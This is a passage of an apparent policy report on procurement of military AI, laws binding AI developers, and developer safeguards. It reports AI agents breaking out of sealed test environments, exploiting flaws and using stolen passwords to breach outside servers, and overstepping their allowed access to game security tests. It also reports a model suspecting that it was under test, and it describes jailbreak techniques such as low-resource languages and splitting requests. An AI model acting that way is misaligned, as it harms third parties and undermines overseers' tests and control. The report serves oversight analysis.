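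1. The army writes the requirement. It asks whether it needs AI at all, then sets conditions that it can test, such as acceptable error rates and the terrain and weather in which the software must work. Suppliers can help by explaining early what their products cannot do.
2. It invites tenders. Each supplier documents how it built and trained its model, what the known limits are and how it tested them. If the army has published its expectations, suppliers can collect this evidence during development instead of reconstructing it later.
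3. It tests the suppliers' claims, either with its own staff or through an independent evaluator. The supplier provides a working version and enough documentation for the testers and the lawyers. Britain began a pilot for this in November 2025, the AI Model Arena, which compares models on performance, reliability, robustness and security.
4. It signs the contract and accepts the product only if it meets the agreed standard. The contract settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for which failures. A 2022 Pentagon plan called for standard clauses on independent testing, on performance monitoring, and on what the supplier must do if the armed forces cannot use the product in line with their ethical principles.
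5. It controls updates. The supplier declares each significant change, and the army repeats the relevant tests and, if necessary, the legal review.
6. It monitors the software in use. The supplier allows audits, provides the records needed to trace an error, and passes on faults that it discovers elsewhere.

Some of these controls already exist for AI tools that write military software. Under Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, suppliers of approved tools must guarantee not to use government data to train public models, and must let officials audit and monitor use. Development teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Pentagon could set similar requirements for software that proposes targets.

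Testing is probably the weakest stage. An army without its own experts has to rely on the supplier's results. In December 2025, the US Government Accountability Office found that Pentagon policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not reflect leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The Pentagon's rules for buying software and urgently needed equipment were better.

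Armies in a hurry also combine stages or move them closer to the front. Brave1, a Ukrainian state programme, runs an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products that military units can buy directly. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulation of military AI, because it fears slowing innovation. This is understandable for a country under invasion, since waiting for better tests also leads to deaths.

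The United States is adopting parts of this approach without facing an invasion. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and a preparatory project that will move buying decisions and money closer to front-line units. The Pentagon will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat tests give the most realistic results, but a failure can kill soldiers or civilians.

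The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the project's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate existing powers where he can. If many units then buy for themselves, the Pentagon will need a way to share what each one learns. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had already advised federal agencies to collect such lessons.

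### Why general-purpose models are harder to control

Testers can show a vehicle detector thousands of images and count its mistakes. A complete test of a large language model is much harder to define, because the same model can summarise reports, write code and rank targets. Its developer did not design it for any particular military task, and an "any lawful use" contract does not limit it to a fixed list of tasks.

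Armed forces could approve each use of a model instead of the model itself. An army could clear a model for summarising intercepted messages, for example, and require separate tests and a separate legal review before anyone uses it to rank targets. This would also make Article 36 easier to apply, since lawyers can assess a defined use in a targeting platform but can say very little about a language model in general. But separate approvals would take longer, and a commander with a capable model already on the network may not want to wait.

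Updates make the problem worse. The January strategy calls for the armed forces to have vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release. That is reasonable for office work but leaves little time to test a model for targeting. A new version can be better on average but worse at one task, such as noticing that two reports of a building's use contradict each other. Testers could check for this by running every version on the same set of past cases with known answers.

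The June memorandum requires a supplier to get approval before it materially changes a system that troops depend on, so the army can keep the old version until it has tested the new one. But the rule could delay an urgent repair if the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, so it would help if the contract included an emergency procedure.

The Pentagon also wants models from several vendors so that it does not depend on one. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to put xAI's Grok on both its classified and unclassified networks. Having several vendors makes it easier to replace one, but test results for one model are weak evidence of how its replacement will behave.

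Inspection also has limits. A buyer that uses a closed model through the cloud may see only its inputs and outputs. Even engineers who have the model's weights often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Several governments raised this "black box" problem in their 2025 replies to the United Nations. The replies also included the concern that generative AI could add uncertainty to a conflict.

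When a model runs on a classified network, its developer may be unable to see how the armed forces use it. Neither side then has enough information to investigate a serious error alone, because the developer knows how the model was trained and the armed forces know how it was used. A contract could provide for a few of the developer's engineers to receive security clearance and require both sides to report incidents to each other.

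### Are existing law and internal policy enough?

Bruun and colleagues report that some governments that resist new rules on autonomous weapons consider existing law sufficient, and there is a good case for this view. Humanitarian law binds commanders whatever tools they use. Armed forces also have a strong interest in weapons that work and respond to commands, and their own rules can be more technical than a treaty and quicker to adapt. Some secrecy is legitimate, because an enemy could exploit a published error rate. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 before the CCW talks on autonomous weapons began, and the directive is still more practical than most of what states have agreed internationally.

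Critics can answer that the law forbids indiscriminate attacks but sets no standard for how much testing is enough. National rules on this vary widely. Britain has a directive for all defence AI, while Ukraine has decided against regulating it. Important parts of these rules are also secret. The new American targeting doctrine is unpublished, and the June memorandum provides for a classified annex.

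The rules are also easy to change. Trump used that memorandum to cancel the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security, along with its guidance. S.4697, a Senate bill before the U.S. Congress, seems to have been written with this in mind. It defines the Pentagon's responsible AI plan as the version in effect on 1 January 2025, so later edits by the department would not change what the bill refers to.

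The criticism that national rules are hard to check is more convincing than the criticism of their content. Many of the rules are sensible, but outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone follows them, and the US Government Accountability Office found gaps when it looked at only 10 projects. That audit also shows that a state can improve oversight without a treaty if its legislature can send auditors into defence programmes. Such audits don't help with China or any other country whose armed forces answer to no independent body.

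Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. Many suppliers sell to several countries, so a company that has prepared the evidence for one demanding customer can offer it to the others at little extra cost. Neither step would prove that an army follows its own rules.

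## Which laws bind AI developers, and where do they stop?

The binding rules most directly relevant to peace and security are the European Union's AI Act, three US state laws, and American and Chinese export controls. The AI Act and the state laws require the largest developers to look for catastrophic dangers in their models and to report serious incidents. Export controls limit who may receive certain chips and technologies. None of these laws governs how an army uses a model it already has in combat. International criminal law can punish company staff who help soldiers commit war crimes, but only if they knew what they were contributing to.

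### The duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. These companies must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the leading models passed some time ago.

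The heavier duties are in Article 55, which SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. A developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
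- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

The risks that companies must assess under the EU AI Act include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies promised much the same in Seoul, but a regulator can now fine a company that doesn't assess these risks.

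The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the short text of Article 55 into procedures. Signing is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a company may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

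Under the code, a developer has two days to file a first report if an incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The first report states what the developer knows at that point and what information is missing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. It also covers safeguard failures and any near misses that seem connected to the incident.

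These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in policing or critical infrastructure, to December 2027 and August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the amendment left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

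Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the penalty for ignoring the request is a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can do no more than issue fines and cannot restrict models from the European market. His claim is too strong as a description of the law on paper, but it is probably right in practice.

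The AI Office also has only about 125 staff for all its work. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers this nowhere near enough, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Getting access to models is also difficult. Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing its successor, Mythos 5, only in September, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports.

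Because of how the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model, its strictest rules may not cover specialised tools that biologists would use, even though they cover chatbots that can explain some biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could lower the barriers to making bioweapons. It also argues that the Commission probably can't classify ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, partly because the Act is ambiguous and partly because the Commission interprets the Act narrowly in its own guidelines. Without that classification, no duty to restrict access to the model applies.

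### The military exclusion

According to the text archived as AGORA's *EU AI Act*, the Act does not apply to AI systems that a company sells, or that anyone uses, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This holds whether the user is an army or a private contractor. *Recital 24* justifies this exemption on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that public international law already governs military activity. The second reason is weaker than it looks because humanitarian law, unlike Article 55 of the Act, does not require a developer to test a model or report an incident.

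The Act exempts only AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so it covers a system that a company sells to both an army and hospitals. It also applies when an army lends a military system to the police for a civilian task. In Tech Policy Press's *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University says that the line between military and civilian use is increasingly blurred, and that some European companies develop military AI while also supplying law enforcement. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is also hard to separate from public security, which the Act covers.

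The exclusion also mentions only AI *systems*, meaning finished products, and not the general-purpose *models* inside them. On a literal reading, a company that sold a model only to defence ministries might still owe the duties in Article 55. The European Commission is unlikely to press that reading against its own member states, and its public summary, *Scope and objectives*, simply describes military AI as exempt.

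### The escaped agents and the research exemption

The Act's first serious test involves AI agents that attacked other companies' computers during testing by their developers. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment. Looking for the answers to a security test, the models found previously unknown software flaws and used these and stolen passwords to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three Claude models had also got out and broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

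OpenAI's technical report in August made its position harder to defend. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that the unreleased model carried out most of the breach and that the EU's reporting rules may not apply to it.

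Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, conclude that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected before a model is released.

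The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Regulators would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, said this was not enough for legal certainty.

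There are three arguments in the text for the Commission's side, and they are not equally good:

- The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were certainly real. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended this.
- Article 55 tells developers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. This is probably the best argument, since it would make little sense to mention development if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.
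- If a model was already on the EU market, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have been, the exemption for work before release no longer protects tests of it. This helps only with part of the case, because the unreleased model was the more active one.

It is also unclear which incidents a company must report. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen code and passwords do not fit easily into any of these categories. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about that attack. It filed no formal report on the later RubyGems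 incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

European Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act. One set, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, and another, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to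 a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that this could happen before the end of the month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and its position was the same two days later, when Stanciuc (2026) published *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

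The outcome will probably depend on politics as well as on Article 2(8). President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. An EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers while it depends on American technology. If the Commission goes ahead and a court later accepts the companies' reading of the exemption, legislators will at least know they have to amend the Act.

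### Three American states

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so the states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

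SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing something such as helping with CBRN weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Companies still choose their own thresholds and measures, but once a company publishes its framework, breaking it is illegal. The law therefore makes the kind of promise that companies made in Seoul legally binding.

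California also addresses unreleased models more directly than the EU does, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Its rules on incidents are weaker. Companies have 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and most of the incidents the law lists involve physical harm. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have been reportable unless the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

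New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and imposes similar duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, which will be annual from 2028. The audit requirement could prove the most useful provision in the three laws, because outsiders can now do very little to check whether a company follows its own framework.

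None of the three laws sets rules for armed forces. SB 53 also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer need not plan for what the Pentagon lawfully does with its model. The state laws may not last in their present form, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

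### Export controls

Export controls can require a company to get permission to sell its product abroad, even if the product has passed every safety test. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed this rule for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, and it now reviews licence applications for them case by case instead of presuming refusal. These rules have more effect on who can train a frontier model than on how developers train one.

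The US government has been less consistent about controlling models themselves. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Export controls affected models again in 2026, when US orders delayed the EU's testing of Mythos for months. The orders were meant to protect security, but they also kept an allied regulator from examining one of the models it most needed to understand. The official who spoke anonymously to AFP admitted that this could happen again.

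American exporters also need a licence for many ordinary products if they know that the buyer will use them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and for some sales to military customers in countries such as China and Russia. Few other laws require a developer to consider who its customer is and what the customer intends. But the controls generally don't cover software already published for everyone.

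China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

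The exception for online access makes commercial sense but weakens the draft's protection against misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need a copy of the model if they can send it questions from abroad.

### Human rights and war crimes

The Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The principles are not binding, but they say that every company should carry out human rights due diligence. This means finding out whether its products or business relationships contribute to abuses, acting on what it finds, and reporting on it. The UN expects more care in conflict zones. A developer selling to an army at war should look at how that army treats civilians, and keep looking after the sale.

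The EU has made part of this compulsory in its directive on corporate due diligence. It narrowed the directive before the duties took effect, so they will start in 2029 and apply only to very large companies. They cover a company's own operations and its suppliers, but on the customer side they cover only activities such as distribution and transport. An AI developer could therefore have to check working conditions at the firm that labels its training data, but would not have to check how a defence ministry uses the finished model.

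Criminal law, by contrast, applies to individuals and to military use. Under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, a person who helps others commit a war crime can be guilty of it too. The court can try an engineer or a chief executive, but not a company.

There are precedents from the chemical industry. In 1946, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, who had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz knowing that the SS used it to kill people. Both were hanged. The court acquitted the firm's gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, because he had no influence over the supply. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government the raw materials for mustard gas.

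The central question is what the accused must have known or wanted. Several international tribunals have convicted people who knew that their help would contribute to a crime, even if they did not want it to happen. The Rome Statute's main provision on assistance is stricter, requiring that the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Another provision of the statute covers people who contribute to a group's crime knowing what the group intends.

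Suppose an engineer keeps a targeting model running for a unit after learning that the unit uses it to find and kill civilians. Under the knowledge standard, the engineer is in serious legal danger, and an executive who approves the work is in even more. It would be much harder to convict a supplier's employee over the strike on the school in Minab, even if it was a war crime, because a prosecutor would have to show that the employee knew of a crime, not just that the software could contain errors.

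A rule based on knowledge also gives companies an incentive not to monitor how their models are used. A developer that monitors an army's use of its model may learn of crimes, and its staff then risk prosecution if they keep supplying the model. They avoid that knowledge if the army runs the model on a classified network that the developer can't see into. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but when the customer insists on secrecy, the developer's ignorance is not obviously deliberate.

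| Law | Who it binds | What they must do | Does it cover military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Not for systems with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No rules for armed forces; excludes lawful federal activity |
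| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No rules for armed forces |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No rules for armed forces |
| US export controls | Exporters of controlled chips and technology | Obtain a licence | Yes, for some foreign military buyers |
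| China's draft export list | Exporters of 23 AI technologies | Register exports now; obtain a licence for restricted ones later | Controls the transfer, not the later use |
| EU due diligence directive (from 2029) | Very large companies | Find and address abuses in their operations and supply chains | Largely leaves out what customers do |
| International criminal law | Individuals, including company staff | Not knowingly or purposely assist war crimes | Yes |

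### One model, three ways of supplying it

Suppose a large Californian developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the model can write code, summarise intercepted messages and help plan a drone attack.

In the first case, the developer sells the model to the public in the EU, so all of Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies. The company has to test whether the model helps with cyberattacks or CBRN weapons, reduce those risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. SB 53 applies as well. If an officer in a European army subscribes and uses the model to plan a patrol, the developer keeps all these duties because the model is still on the civilian market. The Act doesn't cover the army's own use.

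Suppose the developer supplies the model solely to a European defence ministry, inside a targeting system. The AI Act doesn't apply to that system, and the Commission would probably not try to apply it to the model. The developer may need an American export licence. SB 53 still requires a safety framework, and its exclusion for lawful federal activity, as worded, would not apply because a European ministry is not part of the US government. A Californian law might therefore require more of this developer than European law does. The ministry's legal review and the procurement contract would have to address whether the system can distinguish soldiers from civilians, and no civilian regulator would check the answer. If the system then kills the wrong people, the developer has no duty under the AI Act to report it.

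In the third case, the developer publishes the model's weights, and an armed group downloads them a year later. The AI Act exempts open-source models from two documentation duties, but not if they are models with systemic risk (SpringLex, *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also shows no open-source exception to the duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report incidents. The developer therefore has to do all its testing before release, and should take into account that users can remove the safeguards.

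The law has little effect after the release. American export controls generally don't cover published software, and the developer's staff are not accomplices to a crime they knew nothing about. The developer must report a serious incident if it learns of one, but it would receive no logs from the group. The Commission could request a recall, and the company could take the files off its own website, but the group would still have its copy, and nobody has a legal duty, or the means, to switch the model off. Humanitarian law binds the group if it is a party to an armed conflict, and a court could try its members for war crimes if they were captured.

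## What can a developer do to prevent harmful use of its own models?

A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, keep some dangerous material out of its training data, block harmful requests, reserve the strongest version for customers it has checked, and ban accounts that misuse the model. Large companies combine these measures because determined users sometimes get past each of them. Most depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so they stop working once it publishes the model's weights.

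### Responsible innovation as a process

Responsible innovation means identifying, evaluating and reducing the possible harms of a technology during its development. UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) introduces practitioners to the method. Ovink, in *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, reports that doctoral students from 54 countries took part in the related training in 2024. UNODA teaches it as a short series of steps. Suppose a university team has written software that lets ten drones search a mountainside together for a lost hiker:

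1. The team maps the risks. It asks what could go wrong, who could cause it and who would suffer. A militia, for example, could use the same software to find people and attack them. One technique is a fault tree, which starts from a bad outcome and works back through everything that would have to happen first.
2. It decides whether each risk is tolerable, given how likely and how serious it is. The team can accept the risk, reduce it, abandon the project or pass the decision to someone better placed to make it. UNODA considers acceptance unlikely when the risk is to peace and security.
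3. It intervenes. A technical fix changes the product, for instance by removing the function that follows a moving person. A "diffusion fix" changes who receives it, so the team might give the code only to rescue services. If the team can't judge the risk, it takes the question to colleagues, the university or the government.
4. It keeps watching after release, because people find uses that nobody predicted. Before releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models, OpenAI prepared for malware and misleading political content. It then found people using them for spam about a dubious medical product and for racist role play.

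How well a developer can foresee harmful uses of a model depends on who takes part in the assessment. Engineers who have only worked with rescue teams may not consider how a militia could use the model, so UNODA advises including users, ethicists and lawmakers. Boulanin and colleagues concede that a team looking for one kind of risk won't necessarily find others.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

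Large developers of language models rely mainly on benchmarks and red-teaming for the first two steps. A benchmark works like a written exam. For a biology benchmark, specialists write a large set of questions and answers, ranging from undergraduate material to facts that few people outside the field know. The model answers the questions, and another AI system marks its answers. If the benchmark requires classified knowledge, the developer works with a government.

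Automatic marking makes it easy to repeat the exam and compare models. But the result depends on the quality of the questions, it is hard to tell from a score how deep the model's knowledge is, and a model may do well because the answers were in its training data.

Other benchmarks require the model to carry out a task, which gives much better evidence of what an attacker could do than a written exam does. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and records how far a model gets towards taking control of the target. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 32 per cent in July 2026 and never gained full control. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent with their safeguards switched off,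 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for cybersecurity, on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. The model could solve most of them only by breaking out of the environment. It used passwords or files from outside the environment in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, so some of the improvement may not carry over.

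Red-teaming is more flexible than a benchmark, because the testers can change their approach when the model refuses. Microsoft uses its own staff for this, while OpenAI and Anthropic have also brought in outside specialists. The results depend on the testers, and OpenAI found that the experts who tested GPT-4 differed in creativity, motivation and ability. Experts with security clearances may know the most about nuclear weapons, but their employers may forbid them to use that knowledge. Companies' terms of service often make it practically impossible for independent researchers to red-team their models.

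Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, shows that people can still find ways around a model's safeguards after extensive testing. Anthropic tested the model internally and offered outsiders rewards for finding flaws. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. By the end of the month, the discovery of a way around the safeguards had led the US to impose export controls, and Anthropic had built a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported the models' return on 1 July.

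These results could both be correct, since the technique may have worked only on some requests. But the US government evidently didn't consider the absence of a universal jailbreak sufficient.

### Thresholds

Test results prevent harm only if they change what a company does, which is the purpose of the thresholds in safety frameworks.

A company might set its threshold at the point where a model "significantly" improves a malicious person's ability to develop a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has acknowledged that this point is hard to define. Even a model that answers every exam question correctly may be little help to someone who can't keep cultures alive in the laboratory.

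In April 2026, Anthropic held back its model Mythos because it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and gave access to only a small number of organisations. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic said its safeguards had become robust enough. Chris Boehm of Zero Networks, a security company, thought the release was partly because Anthropic wanted to be first on the market.

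Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, because companies publish few technical details of their evaluations. Some companies told Boulanin and colleagues that more detail would help attackers get around the safeguards. That concern is legitimate, but without the details the public can't check whether a company applied its threshold or adjusted it to fit a launch date. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that the frameworks' effect in practice remained uncertain.

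### Removing dangerous training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning something dangerous. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and whose weights it published in November. In July, government testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

Moonshot discovered that material about hacking had become mixed into the text its model learned from in the middle stage of training and into the practice tasks on which it learned by trial and error. The company removed the material from both and kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

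Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent, failing about twice as often.

That is a real reduction, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five. It also outperformed its predecessor, so general progress added more hacking ability than the filtering removed. Filtering probably had a limited effect because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. It might work better for chemical or biological weapons, where more of the danger lies in particular facts, but the Kimi result is no evidence either way.

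Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the material that was filtered out. This takes more skill and money than typing a request, so filtering still hinders less capable attackers.

Moonshot has promised only that its open-weight models won't exceed the cyber capabilities of the best existing models. Under that promise, it can release more dangerous models each time a competitor's closed models improve.

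### Filters

An output filter, or classifier, is an AI system that runs alongside the main model and looks for dangerous requests or answers. When Fable's classifiers detect high-risk work in cybersecurity or biology, a less capable Claude model answers instead. In cybersecurity, high-risk work covers penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and writing programs that exploit flaws. In biology, it covers most research tasks.

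Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged at the launch that the filters would catch some harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. The filters affect some users more than others, since a biologist may trigger them every day while someone drafting letters may never do so. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

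If Anthropic is right, most of the blocks it removed had affected people doing ordinary work. But the number of blocked requests doesn't measure how many dangerous ones got through, which matters more for security.

In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report estimated that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards roughly 50 per cent of the time when they had ten attempts. Fable's filters are newer than that estimate and may well do better. Researchers have got past the safeguards of an older model, GPT-4, by writing in languages for which it had little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Attackers can also split an operation into requests that each look innocent, and a filter that examines one request at a time will probably miss the pattern.

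### Choosing who gets the strongest version

A request to write a program that breaks into a hospital's network could come from the hospital's security team or from a gang planning to extort the hospital. The developer may not be able to tell which from the text alone, but checking who the customer is might help.

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a separate verification programme for each field.

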